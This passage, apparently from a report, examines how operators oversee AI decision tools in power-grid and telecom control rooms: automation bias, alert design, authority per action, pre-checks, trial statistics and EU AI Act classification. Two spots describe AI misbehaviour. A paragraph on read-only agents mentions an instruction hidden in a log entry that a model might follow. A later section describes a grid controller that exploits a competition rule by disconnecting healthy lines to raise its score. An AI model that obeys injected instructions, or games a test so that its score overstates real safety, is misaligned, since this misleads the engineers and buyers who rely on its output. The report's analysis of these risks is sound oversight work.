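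Showing people evidence on every option greatly reduced over-reliance and took no extra time. But the model was wrong half the time, which gives an advantage to any design that makes people agree with it less. If the same percentages applied to a tool that is wrong in only 5% of cases, people who saw the evidence would accept about one fewer wrong answer per 100 decisions than people who saw the prediction, but would reject about six more right ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than about six times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is more likely for a grid switching plan than for BiAn's ranking.

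Evidence can also mislead. For one expensive house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and everyone who saw it chose medium.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit. Its 375 participants estimated how likely it was that each of four people earned more than the median income. Those who could open evidence for and against were no more accurate than those who saw only a recommendation, and they took about 52 seconds per estimate rather than 41. Only 63% opened the evidence every time. The house-price study displayed some evidence by default, which may partly explain why its results differed. Kornowicz's model was also only slightly better than people working alone, so it could not improve their estimates much.

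A recommendation can change people's decisions even if their accuracy stays the same. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a certain theme. People who saw recommendations said yes on weaker evidence, so they tended to miss fewer real themes but accept more false ones. Knowing more about the task did not prevent this shift. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much evidence to say yes as people without AI, but took 48.5 seconds per decision instead of 28.9.

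The shift is not necessarily harmful, because the participants were very cautious to begin with. A grid operator with a lower standard of evidence would prevent more real overloads, but also pay for action against some that would never have happened.

### A warning when the AI is unsure

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition for software that runs a simulated grid by itself and alerts an operator when it predicts that it will fail. The paper assumes that the operator would ideally have 35 minutes' warning to study the problem. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 minutes and an hour before the grid failed, and it had to name one of three regions.

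To discourage constant alarms, the organisers gave each program an "attention budget" of at most three points. Each alarm used one point, and the budget refilled at 1.5 points a day, so a program with no points left had to wait 16 hours to raise another alarm.

The winning program kept the grid running in 16 of 24 simulated weeks. It gave a valid warning in five of the eight weeks when it failed, but its scores imply that only one of those five warnings named the right region. It averaged 0.63 alarms a day, so it must have raised roughly 80 in all. Most were not followed by a failure within the hour, although the program may have solved some of the problems it warned about.

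In the other three failures, the warning came too late to count. An operator who had learned to wait for alarms would have had almost no time to act. Better software does not necessarily make failures easier to predict. Marot and colleagues tested a simple alarm rule on a program that took no action, and the rule gave valid warnings in 21 of 24 failures. On a program that solved problems, it gave valid warnings in only 13. That program had already dealt with the easy cases, and the failures that remained were harder to foresee.

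No operators took part in the competition, and a real person's attention does not recover at a fixed rate. The results show how hard it is to time a useful warning, but not how people would respond to one.

### Setting limits and asking again

*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) proposes an exchange in which the operator can steer GridOptions' search. In two sessions in TenneT's control room, operators explained their reasoning aloud as they worked. Their decisions depended strongly on how much time they had and how far they could rely on the forecast. The researchers, from TenneT and Delft University of Technology, therefore designed three patterns.

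| | Real time | Intraday | Day ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | high | medium | low |
| Forecast uncertainty | low | medium | high |
| Operator's work | limit the search, choose a plan, carry it out | weigh cost against risk and refine plans | compare forecasts and look for patterns |
| AI's work | search fast | search again within new limits | search under different forecasts |
| Result | one plan | a set of plans to apply in steps | groups of plans for different forecasts |

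In real time, the software reports that a line has failed and that the grid needs urgent action. The operator looks at the plans already calculated for that failure, then asks for a new search with the latest data. To get an answer quickly, the operator limits the search to one region and less than five minutes. The software checks whether the grid could also survive another failure, and the operator chooses one of the resulting plans.

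For a problem expected later the same day, the operator starts with the software's existing plans. If most of the good ones use the same configuration at one substation, the operator fixes that configuration and asks what a second substation could add. If congestion remains, the operator fixes both and searches again. This gives the operator a series of steps to take as the forecast becomes clearer. The software keeps recalculating and alerts the operator if the plans stop being sufficient.

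A day ahead, the software might show four forecasts that all include congestion, but differ in where it occurs and how severe it is. The operator picks two that differ and asks for plans for each, then has the software test each plan against the other forecast. A plan that works under both is more robust, but the operator still waits to carry it out because the weather may change.

As the event approaches, the operator's work shifts from deciding what the problem is to choosing a remedy. These patterns would give operators more practice in searching for solutions than a fixed shortlist does. But the limits operators set on the search can also introduce errors. If the best remedy lies outside the chosen region, the software cannot find it, and a poor choice at the first substation affects every later search. Repeated searches also take time. If each search takes five minutes and reading the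 results takes three more, three rounds take 24 minutes.

The team designed the patterns with control-room experts and drew an interface, but has not yet measured whether operators make better decisions with it.

### One screen organised by problem

The interface follows an idea called hypervision, which replaces separate alarm lists and programs with one screen organised by task. At TenneT, operators each have six displays and share a wall of screens. Koster watched operators check one program against another to test their theories about the grid. When a line was overloaded, they sometimes looked only at a chart of line loadings, and information about longer-term problems got in their way.

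In their earlier proposal for an AI assistant, Marot and colleagues suggest that each task on such a screen should include the problem, its priority, the time left, the relevant background and people, and the possible actions with their expected effects. If the software is uncertain, it should give the likely reason, such as missing data or a poor forecast. Operators should be able to change the order of tasks and add their own.

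The time left to act can be much shorter than the time until the overload. In one example, it is 7:00 and the forecast shows possible trouble in one area at 8:30 and in another at 9:00. The only remedy for the 8:30 problem takes so long that the operator must start it within a couple of minutes, although the forecast may still change. The 9:00 problem has three possible remedies and may disappear from the forecast by 8:00.

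A single screen also has a drawback. Koster points out that each program that processes data for the next one takes operators further from the original measurements. Operators need a quick way back to those measurements to tell a real overload from a faulty input.

### Explaining a prediction in plain language

Telecom researchers have worked on explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. Before a company sends data along a new path through its optical fibres, a model can predict how many bits will arrive wrong. If the model predicts too many errors on a path that looks fine, an engineer may want to know why.

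A common method, SHAP, divides a prediction among the model's inputs. Suppose the average prediction is 10 errors per million bits. Knowing only that this path is long raises the prediction to 16, knowing only that the signal packs data densely raises it to 12, and knowing both raises it to 22. Length adds 6 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its share is the average of the two, 8. Dense packing adds 2 or 6, so its share is 4. The shares add up to 12, the difference between this path's prediction and the average prediction.

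The two inputs together add 4 more than the sum of their separate effects, 6 and 2. SHAP can report this interaction too, but with 12 inputs there are 66 pairs to consider. In *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks*, Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) therefore gave the shares and interactions to a language model, which wrote a short explanation. Two experts rated 40 of these explanations and 40 based on a simpler prompt without interactions, without knowing which prompt had produced each one.

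| Rating | Simpler prompt | With interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| Covers the most important points | 88.8% | 95.0% |
| Usefulness, out of 5 | 3.77 | 4.38 |

The difference in correctness is one rating out of 80, so the main gains are in coverage and usefulness. "Correct" here means that the text matches the SHAP values, so a correct explanation of a wrong prediction only describes how the model reached it. The raters were senior researchers who specialise in explaining AI for optical networks, while the explanations are meant for engineers without that expertise.

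Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Grounded Evaluation of Large Language Models for Optical Network Automation*, then looked for a way to compare models with fewer expert ratings. Four experts rated 40 explanations. The team chose the language model whose ratings agreed best with the experts' and used it to judge 100 explanations from each of seven other models. A medium-sized model had the best balance of quality and size. Neither study tested whether engineers make better decisions with the explanations.

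### Answers that cite the measurements

Another approach is to show the data behind a claim. *Preventing Data Hallucinations in Agentic AI for Optical Network Troubleshooting* (Dötterl and Kuipers, 2026) describes a system from the equipment maker Adtran that stops the language model from copying measurements into its answer. If the model claims that errors rose on a customer's connection, it must cite the device, the measurement and the time window. Separate software looks up the reference and inserts the actual data, such as a rise from 0 to 931 errors, as a graph or quotation. If the data don't exist, the user gets a warning.

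This would catch an invented measurement, much like the tickets that ShowNet's chatbot made up, but not a wrong conclusion from real data. For example, the model may attribute a real rise in errors to a bent fibre when the cause is a loose connector. Dötterl and Kuipers describe a laboratory demonstration and report no tests with engineers.

People seem to want the original evidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 people checked factual claims with AI help. They found the source documents useful more often than any other information, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Even so, they used the AI's prediction in about 36% of the cases where it was wrong.

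### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

Several experiments found that explaining an AI's advice mainly makes people agree with it more, although explanations are meant to help them recognise bad advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted incomes or school results with the help of GPT-4o. Some saw only its prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. People who saw explanations followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and were no more accurate. The more persuasive explanations may also have made it harder to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

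*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favourable result, with explanations raising the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations therefore improved results overall, but there was no sign that they helped people tell good advice from bad. They can still be a net benefit when the tool is usually right, but are much less useful when the operator is there to catch the rare serious error.

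Explanations help more when they make advice easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A grid tool could meet this condition by showing each line's limit beside its loading after the proposed action. If the tool only gave a paragraph on why the plan is good, the operator would still have to run the simulation to check it.

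### Deciding first costs time

People may also think more independently if they have to decide before seeing the advice. *AI Watchdog* reports that in simple, one-off decisions, such methods reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But three versions failed in a study of 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

People who have already made a decision may also pay little attention to the AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants took about four seconds over their second decision, and only about half as long when the AI agreed with them. So if an operator and the AI make the same mistake, the operator could stop checking too early because they agree.

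The delay matters most in an emergency. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) cites a study in which people under time pressure responded faster when they saw the advice first, and were about as accurate. If Alibaba Cloud's engineers had to finish their own diagnosis before seeing BiAn's list, they would lose most of the time it saves. Asking them only for a first suspicion would take less time, but it might protect less against wrong advice.

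A reasonable rule is to ask for the operator's own view first in day-ahead planning, when there is time to think, and to show the advice immediately in an emergency. No one has yet tested this rule in a control room.

### One overload alert, written twice

Koster recorded a real overload at TenneT. A line rose from 110% to 120% of its limit, although the forecast had shown no problem. The operator tested two switching options, but neither was enough. Isolating part of the grid solved the immediate problem, but the grid then no longer met the N-1 rule. The operator then arranged for two producers to change their output to relieve the remaining 50 MW. Meanwhile, he found that a plant that had declared 0 MW was producing 70 MW.

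Suppose an AI tool had done this work for him. The names, times and some of the figures in both alerts below are invented. A bad alert might read:

> CRITICAL: thermal violation on BR-0382. Recommended action: isolate section 7. Confidence: 96%. Accept / Reject

The operator would have to translate the numbers into places, as the engineer who tested ACAT did. The alert also does not mention the loss of N-1 security or give a deadline, an alternative or data to check. It is unclear whether the 96% refers to the overload, its cause or the success of the action.

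A better alert puts the most urgent information in the first line, for an operator who has no time to read further:

> **Act by 14:35. The Westdijk–Molenhoek line is at 120% of its limit, up from 110% at 14:10.**
>
> Likely cause: the Molenhoek plant declared 0 MW but is producing 70 MW. The forecast used the declared figure. Call the plant to confirm.
>
> Option A: isolate Westdijk South. This brings the line down to 92% within five minutes, but the grid will no longer meet the N-1 rule.
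>
> Option B: pay producers to change their output by 50 MW. This brings the line down to 95% and meets the N-1 rule, but takes 40 minutes. It is too slow without option A.
>
> Switching at either substation leaves the line above 105%.
>
> Not checked: voltage after option A. Latest measurements: 14:20.
>
> Show measurements / Change limits and search again

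## Which actions may AI take alone, and what tests come first?

The operator in the overload example has 15 minutes to choose between two plans, but some network decisions allow only a fraction of a second, and others matter so little that asking a person wastes time. AI can reasonably act alone when an error does little harm, the company can quickly undo it, and something other than the AI checks the action. Many telecom tasks meet these conditions, but few power-grid tasks do. Showing that a particular tool is good enough is harder, because published tests are small or involve no operators.

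### Four questions about each action

A company should set the AI's authority for each action rather than for the whole tool, since the same agent may be able to read a router's status and shut the router down. In most cases, the company can decide by asking how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could undo it, how fast the network needs a response, and whether an independent check exists.

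| Action | Harm from an error | Undoing it | Time to respond | Independent check | Reasonable authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a router's status | low, but may mislead an engineer | nothing to undo | seconds to minutes | a second tool | AI alone |
| Rerouting traffic with automatic rollback | lost data, dropped calls | usually quick | seconds to minutes | capacity calculation, test traffic | AI alone, within limits |
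| Switching at a substation | overload, at worst a blackout | quick, unless other equipment has tripped | minutes to a day | simulation, including the N-1 rule | human approval |
| Cutting off customers | certain, possibly a danger to life | power returns, but the harm remains | seconds to minutes | measurements of frequency, voltage and line loading | a person, or fixed protection rules if seconds count |

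The last column is a judgement that circumstances can change. Rerouting is riskier if the traffic includes emergency calls or no other spare path exists, so the AI's permission should also depend on such conditions.

An AI agent that can only read network data still poses some risk. An attacker could hide an instruction in a log entry, and a language model might follow it. The agent might then mislead an engineer or leak confidential settings, but it could not change a router's configuration. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a review of 185 sources, includes such attacks among the threats to AI agents in network operation.

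Operators plan much of their substation switching hours ahead, so waiting for a person's approval does little harm. Cutting off customers is harder to judge, because waiting can also do harm. In 2003, cutting off some customers in Ohio in time could have prevented a far larger blackout. The grid company should therefore decide in advance when automatic protection disconnects customers and which customers it disconnects. If there are minutes to spare, an AI tool can propose the disconnection, but an operator should decide.

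Zhang and colleagues argue that an AI's authority should match both what it can work out and what it can verify. By that standard, BiAn should not isolate routers by itself, because engineers still have to confirm its diagnosis.

### Checks before a change

Suppose two links in a telecom network can each carry 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). Link A carries 90 and link B carries 50. An AI agent proposes moving 30 Gbit/s from A to B, which would leave 60 on A and 80 on B.

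The company first limits the agent's permissions. Bilal and colleagues distinguish four levels of authority: an assistant that only reads, an analyst that runs its own queries, a planner that drafts changes or makes a few limited ones, and a controller that acts continuously. They also separate permission to draft a change from permission to apply it. For grid studies, *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) recommends matching an agent's tools to the user's role and logging the agent's actions. Permissions keep an agent within its job, but an agent allowed to reroute traffic can still reroute it badly.

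Next, a simulator predicts what the change would do. It should run separately from the AI and should not rely on the AI's own account of the result. In *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), a set of test problems for AI agents in grid studies, the scoring software likewise recalculates the effect of each action an agent submits.

A grid competition in 2026 offers some evidence that it helps to simulate actions before taking them. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a simulated grid with 186 lines. The controller generates possible actions, some of them from an existing optimiser, simulates most of them over the next ten minutes and picks the best. When the optimiser ran the grid alone, the grid survived the whole week in only 70 of 764 test weeks, compared with 152 when no one did anything.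 The full controller, which simulates the optimiser's proposals before using them, completed 706 weeks with the optimiser and 631 without it. The controller has other components, so simulation does not explain the entire difference, but it probably explains why the optimiser, which did harm alone, became useful.

A simulator cannot catch an error in data that it shares with the AI. Suppose a change adds 30 units of traffic to link B, which can carry 100. If the link's measurement has frozen at 50 while the real traffic is 90, the simulator predicts 80 and approves the change, but the link ends up with 120. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller had a less dangerous data problem. On the competition's platform, it estimated the effects of some actions from the grid's original layout, even after switches had moved. The simulator used the current layout, so it could still reject bad proposals,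 but the controller may have missed some good ones.

For some telecom changes, formal verification software can prove that a property holds for all possible traffic, for example that no visitor's laptop can reach the billing system. But it checks only the properties that engineers specify. At Rogers, proving that every customer could reach the internet might not have revealed the danger of deleting the routing filter, unless someone had also specified a limit on the volume of routing information.

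An approval can also go out of date. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) points out that a digital twin predicts an action's effects but does not determine whether the action should go ahead under current conditions. Telecom networks may have several AI controllers with different goals. Suppose the simulator approves the move to link B at 14:00, and at 14:01 an energy-saving controller halves B's capacity. Each decision was reasonable when it was made, but together they overload the link. Belter and Głąbowski propose recording the assumptions behind each decision and rechecking the decision when one of them changes. They present this as a research direction and have not tested it on a network.

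Hard limits apply whatever the simulator predicts. Separate software might prevent the agent from moving more than 20 Gbit/s at a time or affecting emergency calls. In the frozen-measurement example, a 20 Gbit/s move would still overload link B, but by 10 Gbit/s instead of 20. The grid competition allowed at most one substation change and one line operation per region every five minutes. Such limits reduce the damage from a single mistake, but several permitted steps can still add up to a harmful change. A strict limit can also block a large step that the network urgently needs.

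### Checks during and after a change

In a staged rollout, the agent applies a small part of the change and waits before continuing. For example, it could move traffic to link B in steps of 5 Gbit/s. The first two steps raise B's load to 95 and then 100 Gbit/s. The third raises it to 105, and B starts to drop data. The agent then stops, so the loss is small even though the simulator was wrong.

A gradual rollout works only if the early steps resemble the later ones. Rogers completed five phases of its upgrade before the sixth brought down the network. Grid operators have fewer chances to proceed gradually. They can switch one substation at a time, but they can't partly split a busbar.

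Monitoring also has to measure the result independently. Software that relied only on the frozen measurement of link B would not detect the loss, but test traffic through the link would. Monitoring can also miss a serious problem that affects few calls. At Optus, national call figures looked normal while emergency calls failed.

The company should monitor the AI as well as the network. Leyli-abadi and colleagues include continuous checks for unusual AI behaviour in their framework. AINETUS, the open-source grid assistant from AI4REALNET, has a component designed to predict when an AI agent will fail. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that one of the project's use cases involves alerting the operator when the data are too limited for full autonomy. This alert won't help if the data look complete but are wrong.

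Rollback restores the earlier settings, but it does not reconnect dropped calls or restart power plants that have tripped. Belter and Głąbowski note that some mobile networks use it to resolve conflicts between AI controllers, but only after service has deteriorated. A change can also cut the connection needed to send the rollback command. To guard against this, a router can apply new settings provisionally and restore the old ones itself unless it receives a confirmation within a few minutes.

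The last resort is to take control away from the AI. In the Simplex design, which Belter and Głąbowski trace to safety-critical systems, a simpler controller takes over when the advanced one behaves unsafely. It must take over early enough to prevent harm. If a line's loading rises by two percentage points a minute and the simpler controller needs three minutes to stop the rise, it must take over by 94% loading to keep the line within its 100% limit.

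People need longer to understand and solve the same problem. If an operator needed 35 minutes, the warning would have to come at 30% loading, when nothing looks wrong. Handing control to a person is therefore a realistic fallback only for slow problems. It also fails if the operator no longer has the skill to take over.

Together, these checks can let through far fewer errors than any one of them alone, provided they fail for different reasons. Suppose an AI makes 100 wrong proposals. Simulation stops 90% of them, and monitoring with rollback catches 90% of the rest, so one does lasting harm. But if 20 of the 100 come from faulty data that both checks use, all 20 get through, along with about one of the other 80.

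Nobody seems to have tested a language model through the whole sequence of proposing a change, having it independently checked, executing it and completely rolling it back. Bilal and colleagues found 13 language-model systems for network and IT operations that researchers or companies had evaluated in use or in realistic tests. Eight only read and analysed data, and five could draft or make limited changes. None of the evaluations covered all four steps. The review includes work up to August 2026 but cannot cover systems that companies keep secret. The evidence is therefore much better for reading and diagnosis than for letting a language model change a network.

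### When people are too slow

The case for full automation is clearest where a person has no time to decide, as when a mobile base station must make choices within 10 milliseconds or when the Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed in 90 seconds. Bessa argues in *AINETUS* that the tools in today's control rooms can be too slow for some real-time actions, such as finding a better way to connect the lines. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds and all of them within 10.2 seconds. If software has to wait for human approval in such cases, the problem may spread in the meantime.

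Speed is a reason to automate, but not necessarily to let AI choose freely. A fixed rule, such as the one in a protective relay, can be just as fast. Operators can also approve a plan for a particular failure in advance, and software can carry it out if that failure occurs. Both methods respond quickly and give people time to consider the decision beforehand. However, they cover only the failures that someone foresaw, and an AI controller might handle others.

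The simulated grid in the competition moved in five-minute steps, and even the slowest decision left more than four and a half minutes for a person to review it, so the competition does not show that people would have been too slow. But a week has 2,016 such steps, and reviewing an action at every one would occupy someone day and night. A sensible compromise might let the software make small adjustments and ask an operator about switching.

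The competition also does not show whether the controller is better than an operator, because no operators tried the same weeks. In the final test, the controller kept the grid running in 189 of 208 weeks and failed in the other 19, or 9%. That failure rate would be unacceptable on a real grid, but the simulation included deliberate attacks on lines.

Full automation is easiest to defend for the base station, which makes many small choices within fixed rules and gets quick feedback on each. Having a person supervise each choice would add no protection, since nobody can intervene within 10 milliseconds. The company should treat such a system as fully automatic and test it accordingly. A single switching action on a grid can do far more damage, so letting a fast AI controller act alone there requires much stronger evidence.

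### What AI4REALNET has tested

AI4REALNET has the most detailed public plan for testing AI together with operators. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, published by CORDIS, the EU's research information service, describes a protocol with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios for power grids, railways and air traffic control. Software simulates equipment failures and cyberattacks, and the researchers measure how well the AI copes and recovers. They also plan to measure trust, workload and how well people and the AI work together.

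The combination is valuable because an AI can perform well alone and badly with an operator. But with 62 indicators, it is easy to find a favourable one. If a tool made no difference and researchers tested each indicator at the usual 5% threshold, about three would look significant by chance. A company should decide before the test which indicators a tool must pass, so that good usability, for example, cannot make up for missed overloads.

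AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* states that all results will come from two validation campaigns. In May 2026, the project's public list of reports and papers, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, contained no results from either campaign. Bessa, who coordinates the project, expected the team to combine the components on a computer at RTE in April 2026. The project runs until March 2027.

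Two related results are public. The evaluation of GridOptions included no bad advice, and Krame Kadurha and colleagues' result from the project's competition involved no operators.

Their result also shows how a test can reward behaviour that would be unwise on a real grid. The simulated attacker does nothing in a region if one of the lines it could attack there is already out of service. When the grid is not too heavily loaded, the controller takes advantage of this by disconnecting a healthy line in each of the three regions, without simulating the disconnections first. Over 764 test weeks, this trick reduced the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised the number of weeks the controller completed from 679 to 706.

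Krame Kadurha and colleagues explain the trick and warn that an attacker able to choose another line might exploit the lost spare capacity. A buyer who saw only the score would not know that part of it depended on a competition rule. Before relying on such a score, a grid company should repeat the test with a different attacker and on a model of its own grid.

### Human readiness levels

Technology readiness levels describe how far a technology has progressed from an idea to proven use, while human readiness levels describe how ready it is for the people who will work with it. Wenskovitch and colleagues recommend considering both when introducing AI into a control room.

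Their test of ACAT found a human readiness problem in its numbered locations and a technology problem in its failure to suggest switching lines. The competition controller has run for hundreds of simulated weeks but has no published test with an operator.

The levels are useful for deciding what to test next, but they don't measure safety. A tool could reach a high level after years of ordinary use without anyone having seen how operators respond when it fails.

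### How many trials are enough?

A test without failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If a tool fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the failure rate were any higher, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been more than 95%. For more than about 30 trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

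| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

All eight GridOptions users completed the tasks, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 31%. These eight were the tool's only users at the time, so the result is good evidence about them but much weaker evidence about future users or more difficult operating days. Each operator did 11 sub-tasks, but the 88 sub-tasks can't be treated as independent trials, which would lower the bound to about 3%, because someone who has trouble with one screen is more likely to have trouble with the next.

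A company that wants an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate needs 299 trials if none fail, but 473 if one does. It must also set the number of trials in advance or account for extra ones in the calculation. Otherwise, it could keep testing until the result looked good.

Whether a 1% failure rate is low enough depends on the action. At Alibaba Cloud, where 202 incidents a week reach the operators, an AI with that failure rate would make about two mistakes a week. That may be tolerable if each mistake only isolates a healthy router for a few minutes, but not if it cuts off a town's electricity.

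### Planted errors

A company can safely test whether operators notice bad advice by mixing a few wrong recommendations with many correct ones in a simulator. It should record whether operators accept each recommendation and ask them afterwards what they noticed. Viebahn and colleagues suggest testing whether GridOptions helps operators detect and deal with poor advice.

The first planted error is the most informative. In the space-capsule experiments, people who had seen the aid fail once checked its later advice more carefully, so showing one operator ten errors is not the same as running ten independent trials. If 29 operators each received one wrong recommendation and all rejected it, the upper bound on their miss rate would be about 10%. TenneT had only eight users, so grid companies would probably have to run such a trial together. The result would also apply only to similar errors,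 because operators who notice an impossible switch position may still miss a slightly outdated forecast.

Testing the AI and the operators separately can take far fewer trials than testing them together. Suppose 299 trials show that the AI gives wrong advice at most 1% of the time, and 29 planted errors show that operators miss at most 10% of wrong advice. Wrong advice would then get past the operators in at most about 0.1% of cases. Showing this by testing them together would take almost 3,000 trials. Separate tests give slightly less certainty, since either bound could be wrong, and they assume that operators catch real errors as often as planted ones. Operators may catch fewer real errors, because a situation that confuses the AI may also confuse them.

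### Running the AI without effect

Before an AI controls anything, the company can run it in what is often called shadow mode, connecting it to live data and recording what it would have done while operators run the network as usual. This exposes the AI to missing measurements, unusual weather and planned maintenance without putting customers at risk. Operators should not see the AI's proposals at first, since these could influence the decisions the company wants to compare them with.

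A disagreement with the operator does not prove that the AI was wrong, because both plans might have worked. For example, the operator might relieve an overload by paying a power plant to change its output, while the AI would have switched a substation. Experts or a simulator then have to judge the AI's plan, which no one carried out, and the simulator may contain the same faulty data that the AI used. Shadow mode also can't show how the network would respond to a long series of the AI's actions, because the operator's actions change the situation each time.

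Trials produce evidence quickly for common problems and slowly for rare ones. At 202 incidents a week, Alibaba Cloud could collect 299 incidents in about a week and a half. For a kind of fault that causes 2% of incidents, it would need about 17 months. By then the company might well have updated the AI model, and because an update can introduce new errors as well as remove old ones, the earlier trials would no longer support the same bound. Simulated faults and replays of past incidents can supply some of the missing evidence, and the company can run them again after every update.

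If the AI does well in the tests, the company can let it act with human approval, and later let it take the least harmful actions alone. The permission should cover only conditions similar to those tested. An agent that has rerouted traffic safely on ordinary weekdays has not shown that it can do so during a storm, when several links fail at once and the spare paths are already full.

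## What do laws and regulators require?

Companies that test whether their operators notice bad AI advice mostly do so voluntarily. The EU has adopted detailed rules on how people must oversee high-risk AI, but as of December 2026 these rules are a year from taking effect, and they will probably not cover most tools that advise operators. North American grid standards are binding and set strict qualifications for operators, but contain no specific rules for AI. Regulators have mostly issued voluntary guidance and requests for information on AI in control rooms.

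### The EU postponed its duties to December 2027

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for companies that develop AI systems (providers) and companies that use them (deployers). The strictest duties cover high-risk systems, which include some AI in critical infrastructure. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. It moved the date for critical infrastructure to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

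The delay leaves the main obligations unchanged, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The Act as adopted in 2024 exempts high-risk systems already in service on the start date, unless their design later changes significantly. A tool that a grid company installs in 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years, though an update to its AI model might end the exemption.

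### When is an AI tool a "safety component"?

AI used in electricity supply or critical digital infrastructure is high-risk only if its provider intends it to be a "safety component" in running that infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets two conditions.

- The AI must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and so prevent injury or damage to property. For example, it might stop equipment from starting when something is wrong, or shut it down when conditions become dangerous. Software that only informs people, improves efficiency or defends against hackers does not qualify.
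- The company that uses the AI must be one that an EU country has officially identified as critical. This can include TSOs, power producers, telecom companies, and cloud and data-centre providers.

The second condition creates a practical problem because a critical company does not have to tell suppliers about its status. The Commission suggests that the company use its contract to require suppliers to comply with the high-risk rules.

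Whether a system is high-risk under the EU AI Act depends on the purpose its provider intends, so adding human approval does not take it out of that class. The Act does have exemptions for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. Splitting a system into several cooperating agents does not change its classification, because the Commission would assess the agents together if they serve a high-risk purpose.

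The draft's examples for electricity are hard to reconcile. A tool that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it detects anomalies for an operator to check. A tool that warns the control room of a coming outage so that operators can shift loads in time is also not high-risk.

The Commission's reasons for excluding the warning tool are that it is one precaution among several, it does not act by itself, and a false warning does not cause an outage. The last reason does not account for omission errors by operators who have come to rely on the warnings. The second is also hard to reconcile with the principle that human involvement doesn't affect the classification.

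The draft does not class AI that forecasts grid imbalances, for example for 15-minute intervals, as high-risk. It accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead people, affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but considers the link to harm indirect.

These examples may change because the guidelines are a draft from May 2026, and even a final version would not be binding. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

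### A congestion adviser and a rerouting agent

The table applies the draft to four tools. The classifications are judgements based on its examples, not official decisions.

| Tool | Likely classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser that proposes switching plans for the next day | not high-risk | informs operators but does not itself protect equipment |
| Adviser that serves as operators' main warning of overloads in real time | unclear | resembles examples on both sides of the line |
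| Software that switches lines by itself to prevent damage from overloads | probably high-risk | directly protects equipment |
| Agent that reroutes telecom traffic | not high-risk | improves service but protects nothing physical |

GridOptions belongs in the first row. It would probably stay there even if operators almost always followed its plans, because the classification depends on the tool's intended purpose, not on how people use it.

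The provider of the automatic switching software could still argue that it is not high-risk, because the draft takes account of backup systems that would prevent the damage, and protective relays disconnect a line before it is destroyed. But when relays disconnect one line after another, as they did in the Balkans in 2024, customers lose power even though the equipment survives. A test based on physical damage is therefore poorly suited to a power grid, where the main danger from bad switching is a blackout.

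The same problem is more obvious in telecom. The draft's only high-risk example for digital infrastructure is software that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. It excludes AI that optimises a network, predicts its load, manages trouble tickets or answers questions about maintenance. A rerouting agent that cut off emergency calls could lead to deaths, as the Optus outage did, without damaging any routers. The Act does class AI that evaluates and prioritises emergency calls as high-risk, but that category would not cover an agent that only carries the calls.

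McCann FitzGerald calls the draft's test "a narrow gateway", which seems fair. A telecom company could reach level 4 on TM Forum's scale, where machines do almost everything in selected scenarios, without using any high-risk AI in its network.

### What the Act requires of human oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

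A law that names automation bias is unusual, but being aware of the bias is only weak protection against it. Many participants in the space-capsule experiments accepted a wrong diagnosis despite a warning. The ability to stop a system can also be of little use in practice, as CAISO's operator found with the abort button in 2016.

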